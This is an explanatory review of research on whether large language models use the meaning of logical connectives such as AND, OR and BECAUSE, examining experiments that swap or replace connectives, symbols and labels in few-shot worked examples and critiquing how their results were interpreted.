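# Do Language Models Read Logical Connectives or Only Their Position and Form? Evidence from Altered Prompts

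## What is a connective, and what would it mean to read one?

A connective is a word that relates two statements, such as AND, OR, BECAUSE, SO or ALTHOUGH. "The shop is open and it is raining" makes a different claim from "the shop is open because it is raining", although both contain the same two statements. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they place connectives fluently. This fluency doesn't show that they use what the connectives mean, because a model could write AND where it usually goes and reach the right conclusion some other way.

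Researchers test this by altering connectives in the prompt, the text they give the model, and checking how the output changes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?*, swapped bracketed connectives in solved examples and concluded that the models responded mostly to the presence of some marker. Here, a marker is any token in the connective's place, whether a real connective or a nonsense word. Judging such a conclusion requires knowing precisely what each connective contributes and what a model that ignored that contribution would do.

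### AND, OR and a lamp with two switches

Suppose a lamp lights if switch A is up AND switch B is up. A second lamp lights if switch A is up OR switch B is up. Each switch has two positions, so there are four cases.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp with AND | Lamp with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | on | on |
| up | down | off | on |
| down | up | off | on |
| down | down | off | off |

This is a truth table, with "on" in place of "true". In classical logic, the table is the whole meaning of the connective. Once we know whether each part is true, we can use the table to work out whether the combination is true. Logicians call such connectives truth-functional.

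AND and OR agree in two of the four rows, where both switches are up or both are down, and differ in the two mixed rows. A question about a lamp with both switches up has the same answer under either rule, so a correct reply is no evidence that a person or a machine noticed which word was there. Adding switches helps because the rules then differ in a larger share of the possible states. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) defines AND as the rule that every condition must hold and OR as the rule that at least one must. Under these definitions, the two agree only when all the switches are up or all are down, so they differ in six of the eight states with three switches and in fourteen of the sixteen with four.

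In everyday speech, "or" can suggest "not both". A waiter who offers soup or salad, for example, is not usually offering both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) sets out the philosopher Paul Grice's explanation, which treats "not both" as an inference listeners draw in conversation rather than part of the word's meaning. A speaker who knew that both were true would normally have said "and", so the listener concludes that they are not both true. Speakers can cancel this inference without contradicting themselves, as in "Mary invited John or Bill or both". The inference also disappears under negation. If "or" meant "one and not the other", it would make sense to deny that Mary invited John or Bill on the grounds that she invited both, but nobody would do so.

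Under the exclusive reading, the top row changes, so the lamp is off when both switches are up. It is still on when only one switch is up and off when both are down. Staircase lamps work this way, so that flipping either switch always changes the light. A model that answers "off" for an OR lamp with both switches up may be using the exclusive reading, as a diner would. That answer is hard to mark wrong unless the prompt says "or both".

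### Why BECAUSE has no truth table

Cain (1999), in *Teaching Truth-Functional Conditionals*, gives logic students two sentences, "Sam sought shelter" and "Betsy breathed". Joining them with "and" makes a sentence that is true if both parts are true. For "because", the truth table has a question mark in the row where both parts are true, since their truth doesn't settle whether Sam sought shelter *because* Betsy breathed. The "because" sentence is false in the other three rows, since at least one part is false.

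Schnieder (2011), in *A Logic for ‘Because’*, makes the same point with two sentences, "JFK died because he was shot" and "JFK died because Chernobyl exploded." Every clause in them is true, but only the first sentence is true as a whole. So BECAUSE requires an explanatory link as well as two true statements, and that link has to come from knowledge of the world.

Anyone who wants to swap connectives and score the result has to consider how each swap affects truth. "P because Q" implies "P and Q", but the reverse fails, so replacing BECAUSE with AND weakens a claim, while replacing AND with BECAUSE can make a true sentence false. Exchanging the two statements joined by AND or OR doesn't change the truth value. But if "The lamp is on because switch A is up" is true, exchanging its statements makes it false, at least if explanation runs only one way. Schnieder accepts that rule for typical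 cases but notes that philosophers dispute whether it has exceptions. SO expresses the same link with the reason first, as in "Switch A is up, so the lamp is on." Logicians usually give ALTHOUGH the same truth table as AND and treat the contrast it signals as separate from its truth conditions, so swapping those two may leave every truth value unchanged.

BECAUSE also has what Schnieder calls an evidential use. "The lamp must be on, because the room is bright" gives a reason for believing that the lamp is on, even though the lamp explains the brightness. This use is common in written-out reasoning, and a test that doesn't distinguish it from the explanatory use can mark a good step as backwards.

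### A prompt with worked examples

Most of the early tests used few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defined this as giving the model a few demonstrations of a task at the time of use, without changing its weights (the numbers fixed in training). A demonstration here is a worked example, meaning a solved problem placed before the real one. The paper typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations. A prompt with one demonstration is called one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction is called zero-shot.

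A worked example can show the answer alone or the steps that lead to it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, named such steps a chain of thought, and the term now covers steps that the model writes as well as steps in the prompt. Here is a short few-shot prompt with chains of thought, in the bracketed style that Yan and colleagues used:

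```
Definition: "X AND Y" is true when X and Y are both true.

Problem: A lamp lights if switch A is up AND switch B is up.
Switch A is up. Switch B is up.
Reasoning: [BECAUSE] switch A is up [AND] switch B is up
[INFER] the lamp is on.
Answer: on

Problem: A lamp lights if switch A is up AND switch B is up.
Switch A is down. Switch B is down.
Reasoning: [BECAUSE] switch A is down [AND] switch B is down
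[INFER] the lamp is off.
Answer: off

Problem: A lamp lights if switch A is up AND switch B is up.
Switch A is up. Switch B is down.
Reasoning:
```

The model continues from the last line. In a good continuation, it repeats the bracketed pattern, infers that the lamp is off, and answers "off".

These two worked examples teach AND poorly because they show only the states in which AND and OR agree. Of the sixteen possible rules for a lamp with two switches, four fit both examples: AND, OR, "follow switch A" and "follow switch B". If the problems did not spell out the rule, the examples could not show that a model was wrong to answer "on" to the last one. Liu and colleagues guard against this by counting a failure against the model only when the examples fit just one of the candidate rules.

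Few-shot prompts matter less than they used to. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that worked examples mainly guide the output format of capable recent models, though they still help older and weaker models reason. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, with no example to copy.

### Three accounts of what a model does with a marker

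Perhaps the model uses the meaning of the word, having learned something like the truth tables for AND and OR in training. On this view, worked examples teach it little. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that examples often just indicate which of a model's existing skills to use. They point to translation, where a handful of sentence pairs can't teach French, so a model that translates after seeing them must have learned French already.

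The model may instead infer the marker's role from the worked examples. If the lamp is on only when both switches are up, the model treats whatever word appears in the rule as meaning that both must be up. The argument from translation is weaker here, because four examples can completely specify a two-switch rule, while ten are far too few to teach French. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the use of prior knowledge "task recognition" and the learning of a new mapping from the prompt "task learning".

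The remaining possibility is that the model registers only the connective's position and form. It would then detect that something stands between two statements and that the statements belong together. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four things that worked examples supply: the pairing of inputs with correct answers, the kind of text the inputs come from, the range of possible answers, and the format. A model could use the last three and ignore the first. Yan and colleagues apply a similar idea to connectives, suggesting that the brackets signal a link between neighbouring sentences and that the word inside has little effect. The model would then have to get its answer from another source, such as the facts in the problem or the most common answer to problems of that type.

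These accounts make different predictions when the marker changes. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to answer labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, comparing ordinary labels with flipped ones ("negative" for good reviews) and unrelated ones ("foo" and "bar"). The same design can be used for connectives, but it needs some care because a label is the answer itself, while a connective is one word inside the problem.

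This example uses a prompt with no definition and no reasoning lines. The worked examples cover all four switch states, and the lamp is on only when both switches are up. The final problem is about a fan with one lever up and one down, and the fan's rule contains the same marker as the examples. In the last row of the table, the prompt contains two sets of examples, one for each nonsense word.

| Marker | Uses learned meaning | Infers role from examples | Registers position only |
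|---|---|---|---|
| AND | off | off | some answer, on or off |
| OR, with the examples' answers unchanged | on | off | same answer as with AND |
| BANANA | no help from the marker | off | same answer as with AND |
| BANANA for "both", APPLE for "at least one" | no help from the marker | off with BANANA, on with APPLE | same answer for both |

Replacing AND with OR, another real connective, is a swap, while replacing it with BANANA is a nonsense substitution. The swap separates learned meaning from the other two accounts, but it may not separate those two from each other. A model that ignores the marker can still copy "off" from examples with one lever up and one down. The last row removes this shortcut because the same lever pattern now goes with both answers, and only the marker determines which is correct. Deleting the marker tests whether only position matters. If so, an empty slot should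 do more damage than a wrong word.

Real models may well do more than one of these things at once. With an ordinary prompt, prior knowledge and the examples support the same answer, so their effects can't be separated. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether few-shot prompting involves learning a task or recognising one. Nonsense words don't completely settle the question either. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might match the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has, so a model that handles BANANA correctly may have inferred that BANANA means AND. BANANA also has associations of its own. A nonce word, an invented word such as "wug", has fewer, though probably not none. Pan and colleagues found that even the label "0" was biased towards "negative", and they drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt to cancel such biases.

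### Where to make the change, and what to measure

The lamp prompt has connectives in four places, and a change in each asks something different of the model.

Changing the worked examples in a prompt does not change the final problem or its correct answer. A model that reads the final problem perfectly can ignore the altered examples, so we cannot tell from steady accuracy after such a change whether a model reads connectives very well or not at all.

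A redefinition changes what the connective means within the prompt. For example, "X AND Y" might now count as true when at least one of the two is true, so the correct answer for the mixed state becomes "on". This conflicts with the learned meaning. A model that keeps answering "off" has failed to follow the instruction, but it may know the ordinary meaning of AND very well.

Replacing AND with OR in the question itself changes the correct answer, usually called the label, if the switches are in different positions, but not if they match. The edit is label-changing in the first case and label-preserving in the second. A model that reads connectives should change its answer only after a label-changing edit.

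The last place is the model's own reasoning. A researcher can stop the model partway, replace a connective it has just written, and let it continue. If the rest of the text goes on as before, the later steps did not depend on that word.

Researchers must separately choose what to measure. The final answer is the easiest thing to score, but the wording of the output may not match it. A model may copy OR from the worked examples into its reasoning and still give the answer that AND requires. Researchers can also ask the model to state the rule. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate task from predicting the next answer, because a model can predict correctly without having recovered the rule that generated the answers.

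We can also measure how answers change between paired items, which are two problems that differ in only one element. Strict pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct, so a model gets no credit for giving the same answer to both members of a pair whose correct labels differ. The flip rate is the share of items whose answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after an edit. Average accuracy can hide flips because gains on some items offset losses on others.

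All of these scores depend on which answer counts as correct after the change, and papers choose differently. Jerry Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the examples but grade against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples perfectly scores 0%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) grades against the flipped labels, so the same behaviour would score 100%. It grades against the original labels only when the labels in the examples are random.

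## What happens when connectives in the worked examples are swapped or replaced by nonsense?

In large models, accuracy barely changes. Yan and colleagues gave a model with 200 billion parameters four worked examples before each science question, and it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. When random words replaced the connectives in those examples, it scored 93.4%. They concluded that the models register a link between neighbouring sentences but do not grasp its logic. The scores suggest that large models learn little from the connectives in worked examples. They don't show whether the models can read a connective, because the correct answers did not depend on which connectives the examples contained.

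### What the researchers changed

Yan and colleagues tested which parts of a worked example help a model reason. They divided each example into the text (the question and its accompanying facts), the reasoning chain (the statements leading to the answer) and the pattern (the markers and other fixed symbols). They then replaced one part at a time and left the final problem unchanged.

Each reasoning step has three marker slots, filled by BECAUSE, AND and INFER (meaning SO). The researchers replaced the text or the chain with material from either another problem in the same dataset (in-domain) or Wikipedia (out-of-domain). They replaced markers with either a word from the list BECAUSE, AND, OR and INFER (in-domain) or a random word (out-of-domain). Their template puts a replacement in every marker slot. They also describe narrower changes, in which they exchanged AND with OR, OR with BECAUSE,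 or AND with APPLE or BANANA.

The problems came from a collection that Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *LogiCoT*, assembled to train smaller models. It contains about 69,000 logic problems with written-out reasoning. Yan and colleagues used three kinds of problem from it:

- Entailment Bank has school science questions, each with a proof that leads from listed facts to the answer.
- Folio, as they used it, asks the model to translate ordinary sentences into logical notation.
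- MRC, short for machine reading comprehension, has multiple-choice questions about a passage. They report no marker replacement for it.

The experiments used the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of Alibaba's Qwen, with 7, 14, 72 and 200 billion. Each model received zero, four or eight worked examples.

One Entailment Bank problem asks why the constellation Leo appears in different parts of the sky during the year. The answer is that Earth revolves around the sun, and the proof takes two steps. Here it is in shortened wording, before and after AND becomes BANANA:

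```
Before
[BECAUSE] Leo is a constellation [AND] constellations contain stars
[INFER] Leo contains stars
[BECAUSE] Leo contains stars [AND] Earth's orbit makes stars
appear in different places over the year
[INFER] Earth's orbit makes Leo appear in different places
over the year

After
[BECAUSE] Leo is a constellation [BANANA] constellations contain stars
[INFER] Leo contains stars
[BECAUSE] Leo contains stars [BANANA] Earth's orbit makes stars
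appear in different places over the year
[INFER] Earth's orbit makes Leo appear in different places
over the year
```

### Accuracy with intact and random markers

The table gives percent accuracy on Entailment Bank. Each prompt contained four worked examples, except in the first column of scores. In the last column, the text of the examples came from other problems in the dataset.

| Model | No examples | Intact examples | Random markers | Replaced text |
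|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | 56.4 | 53.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.2 | 76.7 | 71.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.8 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 53.5 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 72.1 | 78.7 | 73.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 76.4 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 200B | 80.9 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 90.2 |

Random markers changed the three largest models' scores by at most 0.6 points. Replacing the text lowered the four smaller models' scores by 14 to 34 points, leaving them below their scores with no examples. Part of that gap reflects how much the researchers changed. The Leo problem has 25 sentences of context, while its proof has only six markers. Replacing the text, unlike changing the markers, also pairs a question with an answer that doesn't fit it.

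Yan and colleagues write that swapping connectives "did not significantly impact" accuracy and that nonsense words did not meaningfully reduce it. This fairly describes the large models but not the small ones. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when random markers replaced intact ones.

| Model | Entailment Bank, 4 examples | Entailment Bank, 8 examples | Folio, 4 examples | Folio, 8 examples |
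|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.6 | −3.8 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.8 | −2.8 | −8.7 | −8.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −3.4 | −3.9 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 14B | −5.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 72B | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen 200B | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.4 |

For the four models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 3.4 points on average. For the three larger models it rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was about zero.

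The largest drop was Llama 2 13B's on Folio, from 72.4% to 63.7% with four examples. It had scored 68.2% with no examples, so the altered examples were worse than none. Some of the smaller losses also look more serious when compared with the gain from intact examples. Four intact examples raised Qwen 14B's score on Entailment Bank by 6.6 points, and random markers removed 5.2 of those points.

These losses don't prove that the small models were reading the connectives, because an unexpected word in brackets might disturb a small model wherever it appears. Testing this would require replacing some other tokens with random words too, and the researchers report no such comparison.

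It is also hard to say how much of this is chance, since Yan and colleagues give no error bars and no number of test problems. LogiCoT has 1,840 items of the relevant type, which matches the size of the whole Entailment Bank. The original test set has only 340 questions. The rise from 92.8% to 93.4% amounts to about 11 questions in the first case and two in the second, so it is no evidence that random markers help. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 340, so the researchers probably used a different set or averaged several runs.)

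The Folio loss is harder to dismiss as chance. *FOLIO* (2022), the source of those problems, has only 226 test examples, so a random difference of about four points would not be unusual. The drop was 8.7 points, about twice that, and Llama 2 13B lost almost as much with eight worked examples.

### Large models ignored much more than the markers

Changing anything else in the worked examples affected the large models' scores almost as little. When Yan and colleagues replaced the statements in the reasoning chain with statements from other problems, Qwen 200B still scored 92.2% on Entailment Bank with four examples. When they replaced each example's text with a Wikipedia passage, it scored 91.8%.

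This seriously weakens their inference about connectives. If steady accuracy after a change of markers shows that a model doesn't understand AND, then steady accuracy after a change of statements should show that it doesn't understand the statements. That conclusion is implausible for a model that gets nine questions in ten right. More likely, a large model takes the output format from the worked examples and bases its answer on the final problem.

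Yan and colleagues observe that the examples helped to standardise the output format, which can raise a score without improving reasoning. In a test on school arithmetic, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* traced an apparent benefit of worked examples to the scoring script, which took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box and then kept writing, so the script marked correct answers wrong. Once the researchers corrected the script, prompts with no examples did best. It is not known whether something similar contributed to Qwen 200B's rise from 80.9% without examples to 92.8% with four.

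### Did the answer ever depend on the marker?

It is hard to see how it could have on Entailment Bank, because the dataset's notation has no symbol for OR. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, built the dataset by having trained annotators write out how each answer follows from known facts. The resulting 5,881 reasoning steps use only two symbols, "&" for "and" and "->" for "entails". *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022), which describes a system for generating such proofs, also defines every step as going from a conjunction of premises to a conclusion.

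The marker between two premises in these proofs is therefore always AND. Because it never varies, it doesn't help a reader distinguish one case from another, and any other token could separate the premises just as well.

The inferences rest on the content of the statements. In one step that Dalvi and colleagues print, the premises are that a reflective object reflects light and that a mirror is a reflective object, and the conclusion is that a mirror reflects light. The phrase "reflective object" connects the two premises. Without the AND, the premises would be two assertions in a row, and the conclusion would still follow.

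Putting OR between the premises makes a step invalid. "Leo is a constellation or constellations contain stars" doesn't imply that Leo contains stars. Yan and colleagues note that conclusions resting on AND do not stay valid under OR. But the problem also lists both statements as facts, so the conclusion remains true even though the line in the proof no longer supports it. A score based on the final answer can't distinguish a valid step from an invalid one that reaches the same conclusion.

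The order of the output may matter too. Liu, Teng and colleagues print the Leo item with the answer first and the bracketed proof at the end. If Yan and colleagues kept this order, each model gave its answer before it wrote any markers. A model may also have learned the answer in training, because the questions are published grade-school science questions.

Folio is a better place to look for an effect because its problems often depend on OR. One problem states that there are six types of wild turkey, and that Tom is a wild turkey but is not any of the first five types. It follows that Tom is the sixth type, an Ocellated wild turkey. This inference works only because the first premise joins the six types with OR, since AND would make every wild turkey all six types at once.

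Yan and colleagues, however, used Folio to test whether the models could translate sentences into notation, not whether they could solve such problems. The symbol for OR is part of the answer in this task. Their "pattern" category includes key symbols, so the replacements on Folio may have affected the notation the models were supposed to produce. That could help explain the large drop in accuracy for Llama 2 13B, which might have copied a wrong symbol into its translation. This is a guess, because the paper reports accuracy without explaining what counts as a correct translation.

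### Would a competent reader also treat BANANA as a local label?

Someone who saw four proofs with [BANANA] between the premises would probably take the word as an odd way of writing "and", or as a divider, and then move on to the new problem. Neither response shows any weakness in logic. Even if each slot contained a different random word, as the template allows, the reader could still rely on position. Yan and colleagues contrast language models with human reasoners in their introduction, but they ran no human comparison.

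The closest human evidence concerns strange instructions. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and four models pairs of sentences with a yes-or-no question. The underlying task was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Some items replaced the instruction with an irrelevant remark, such as a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. People mostly ignored the remark and did the underlying task, scoring 79%, while the models scored between 67% and 83%.

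When a misleading instruction asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on the underlying task. The models GPT-4 and T0++ scored 100% on the task because they ignored the question. Across all the misleading instructions, though, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did.

BANANA resembles the irrelevant remark, since it suggests no alternative reading. OR is more like the misleading instruction, because its meaning conflicts with the proof. If people treat connectives as they treat instructions, a model that ignores BANANA behaves much as they would, but a model that ignores OR may not.

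Worked examples complicate this comparison because they show the reader which answers count as correct. In a small pilot with students, Webson and colleagues told one participant to judge paraphrases but gave feedback based on whether the second sentence followed from the first. The participant soon worked out the real task and answered accordingly. Another participant, told to judge grammar, never settled on a consistent reading of the task. A careful person who saw OR in four otherwise sensible proofs might well decide that the writer meant AND. One pilot about instructions can't establish how often people would do this, but it makes a model's steady accuracy after such a swap weak evidence that the model reasons unlike a person.

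### The different swaps share one column

BANANA and OR call for different responses, so their results should be reported separately. Yan and colleagues report in-domain and out-of-domain replacements separately for the text and the reasoning chain, but for the markers they report a single column headed "Random".

The heading suggests that the column covers only random words. Yet the paper cites the same table as evidence that exchanging AND with OR made little difference, which would mean the column also includes those swaps, perhaps averaged with the nonsense substitutions. If there were equal numbers of each, a four-point loss from OR and no loss from BANANA would then appear as a two-point loss from "random" markers. Such a difference between OR and BANANA would be the most interesting result the experiment could have produced, because it would mean that the marker's meaning mattered.

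Some of the in-domain replacements may not have changed anything. The template fills each slot with a word from BECAUSE, AND, OR and INFER, and it doesn't exclude the original word. If the researchers chose each word with equal probability, a slot would have kept its original marker a quarter of the time.

### The models copied the swapped words

When Yan and colleagues swapped AND and OR in the worked examples, the models also swapped them in their own reasoning, but their answers stayed about as accurate as before. The researchers don't report how often this happened or whether BANANA also appeared in the outputs.

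Copying is hard to explain if a model registers only that some token stands between two statements, which is the simplest version of the position-only account. Nothing in that account would lead a model to write OR instead of its usual AND. These models registered which word was in the slot and wrote the same word in the same place.

The copied OR is also the best evidence Yan and colleagues have for their own view. A model that joins two premises with OR and then draws a conclusion that needs both has written a bad argument. A reasoner who paid attention to the word should have objected or corrected it. But the prompt called for a continuation in the style of the examples, which all contained the same mistake, so the model may have followed the format without endorsing the logic. The experiment can't distinguish this from inattention to the word, because the models were not separately asked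 whether the step was valid.

### How far the conclusion goes

Yan and colleagues claim that the models do not use the meaning of AND or OR. Steady accuracy when the examples are altered can't establish this, because a model that uses the meaning of both words can still answer correctly without relying on the examples.

They also claim that the bracketed marker signals a link between sentences, but they never tested this by deleting the markers. Every prompt with worked examples kept the brackets, even when all the statements around them came from Wikipedia. The only prompts without brackets had no examples, so they also lacked everything else that an example supplies.

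The abstract gives a different impression of the findings. Yan and colleagues write there that altering "certain words" in the context, or changing the concepts of logical terms, can leave a model's outputs "significantly disrupted". Random markers did not disrupt the large models' answers, though someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that replacing AND with BANANA would. In the introduction, the researchers list resilience to such changes among their main findings. The abstract's claim is true of the small models when the text of the examples changed, and perhaps of the wording of outputs that copied a swapped connective. It may also refer to the separate test of redefined connectives, but models that failed that test usually kept answering as before.

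### Newer models

A search of papers published since mid-2024 found no replication of the marker swap on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. These results come from models that are several generations old.

Two related experiments suggest that the difference between large and small models persists. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models from Llama 2 up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. For logic problems, they left the connectives alone but added distracting facts to the worked examples and shuffled the premises, while keeping every example correct. Across their logic, arithmetic and sentiment tasks, such edits could lower accuracy substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports a cruder test in which "XXX" replaced half of all the tokens in worked mathematics examples, presumably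 including many connectives. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, did as well as before or slightly better.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of connectives. A model that is unaffected by changes to connectives in worked examples may still be affected by changes to those in its own reasoning. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) reports that randomly replacing a connective in the model's own reasoning leads to wrong answers more often than replacing another token does.

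## Do other faults in worked examples matter more?

Yes, models lose a lot of accuracy when the reasoning in a worked example doesn't fit its question or its steps are in the wrong order. They lose far less, often only a little, when the example contains wrong numbers, wrong equations or even invalid steps. The insensitivity to markers that Yan and colleagues found in large models therefore looks like one case of a wider tolerance for errors. Some recent models also do just as well with no worked examples, so we can learn little about those models by changing a connective in an example.

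### Symbols, equations and wording

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided the reasoning in a worked example into symbols, patterns and text. In arithmetic, the symbols are the numbers, the patterns are the equations, and the text is everything else. They altered one of these at a time and left the final question unchanged. Their main results come from Google's PaLM-62B, and they report that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex behaved similarly.

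One example is about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The table lists versions of the example's reasoning, in shortened wording, and the model's accuracy with each on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Change to the examples | Reasoning in the example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, answer only | (none) | 10.11 |
| None | Shawn had 5 toys and got 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. | 27.37 |
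| Abstract symbols | Shawn had α toys and got λ more. α + λ = π. | 25.70 |
| Wrong equation | Shawn had 5 toys and got 4 more. 5 + 4 = 7. | 24.39 |
| Unusual word order | With 5 toys, Shawn started. 5 + 4 = 9. | 23.22 |
| Equation removed | Shawn had 5 toys and got 4 more. | 21.46 |
| Different people and objects | Teddy had 5 cookies and got 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. | 16.60 |
| Text removed | 5 + 4 = 9. | 10.01 |

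Greek letters cost less than two points, and false equations cost three. Removing the text cancelled the whole benefit of the reasoning, and so, they report, did deleting all the symbols. (Their description of the "equation removed" prompt says that they kept only the equations, but the example they print has the text and no equation.)

In one of the two rows with new content, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put Greek letters in both the example's question and its reasoning. In the other, they changed Shawn's toys to Teddy's cookies in the reasoning but left the question about Shawn, and accuracy fell by almost 11 points. The mismatch seems to have hurt accuracy more than the strange symbols did.

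Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) add in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, the published version of the study, that about 13% of the model's arithmetic outputs contained Greek letters. The model still answered 36.5% of those problems correctly, which is better than its overall score. Yan and colleagues similarly found that their models copied OR from the examples without losing accuracy.

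Faults in the examples seem to hurt accuracy less in arithmetic than in some other tasks. In a sports task, the model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, which depends on whether the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport. Sound reasoning in the examples raised accuracy from 71.08% to 93.67%. When the examples assigned athletes and activities to the wrong sports, accuracy fell to 46.02%, slightly worse than guessing.

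Madaan and colleagues explain this by what the examples have to convey. An arithmetic question makes the task obvious even if the example contains a false sum, while "Is this sentence plausible?" could mean many things. The model may instead have imitated the examples and assigned sports at random, which would put its answers close to chance. Under either explanation, the content of these examples mattered a lot.

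The claim that abstract symbols have little or no effect is also too strong for a task about dates, where replacing actual dates with the word "DATE" lowered accuracy from 45.18% to 37.41%. That drop is more than half of what the reasoning had added. In a sorting task, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 80.0% when the examples used larger numbers than the questions, and to 64.8% when the examples had numbers in the wrong order.

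The researchers also made a change that resembles replacing markers. They shortened the sports reasoning to lines such as "Jamal Murray → basketball", with an arrow in place of the words relating the athlete to the sport. All four models they tested did at least as well as with full sentences. But the arrow had the same role in every example and is a common sign for a link, so this is a much milder change than substituting BANANA.

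### Invalid steps cost less than irrelevant ones

A false equation is a single error in an otherwise sensible argument. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote examples whose reasoning didn't support the conclusion at all. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The invalid steps are to find that the sister has 10 more than Leah, add 10 to 35, and subtract an unexplained 6, which gives the correct answer, 39.

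They tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that take several steps to answer. They changed the "bridging objects" (the numbers or names that lead to the answer) and the wording around them separately. The Bamboogle scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Reasoning in the examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle F1 |
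|---|---|---|
| None, answer only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Numbers or names in the wrong order | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Wording in the wrong order | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| Both in the wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that validity matters only a little, because the model kept over 80% of its performance when the examples' reasoning was invalid. That figure overstates how much the invalid reasoning helped, since the model could already solve some problems without any reasoning to copy. On GSM8K, valid reasoning added 33 points and invalid reasoning added 24, or 73% as much. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the model solved 134 problems only with the valid examples and 62 only with the invalid ones.

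Even so, relevance and order mattered more. The model did worse on GSM8K when the reasoning in its examples was entirely irrelevant than when the examples had no reasoning. In 15 of the 20 outputs the researchers read from the first condition, the model strayed from the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

The results for order are the most relevant to connectives. Shuffling the wording lowered GSM8K scores by almost 23 points, while shuffling the numbers lowered them by about 13. The wording includes expressions such as "originally", "so in total" and "after eating", which connect one step to the next. But the researchers moved whole phrases, so the drop may come from the general disorder of the text rather than from those words in particular.

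The model did not imitate the bad logic. When its final answer was right, it had almost always reached it by valid steps, even after seeing only invalid ones. By contrast, Yan's models copied the swapped connectives into their outputs. This is probably because a swapped OR appears in the same place every time and is easy to copy, whereas each invalid argument goes wrong in its own way, so there is no pattern to copy.

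Critics objected that such findings rested on a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore tested Codex on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, where earlier models had scored below the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three examples with invalid reasoning but correct final answers. On average, Codex scored highest when the examples had valid reasoning, slightly lower when the reasoning was invalid, and lowest when they gave only answers. Results varied widely between tasks, and no kind of prompt did best on all of them.

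One of their examples misuses the word NOT. It evaluates "not ((not not True))", which is false because the two inner NOTs cancel out. The invalid version claims that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, drops one NOT at a time, and also ends at "False". NOT applies to one statement instead of relating two, but it has a truth table like AND and OR, so this is close to an example that misuses a connective. The effect of this error can't be determined from an average over 23 tasks.

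Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in three of the published prompts that they had meant to use as valid examples. The prompts had worked well enough that nobody had noticed the mistakes. One prompt gives the product of −61 and −3 as 123, which is the product of −41 and −3.

### Random labels and reversed labels

Errors in the answers follow a partly similar pattern. Min and colleagues tested six models, each with two methods of prediction, on 26 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment or choosing the right ending for a story. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

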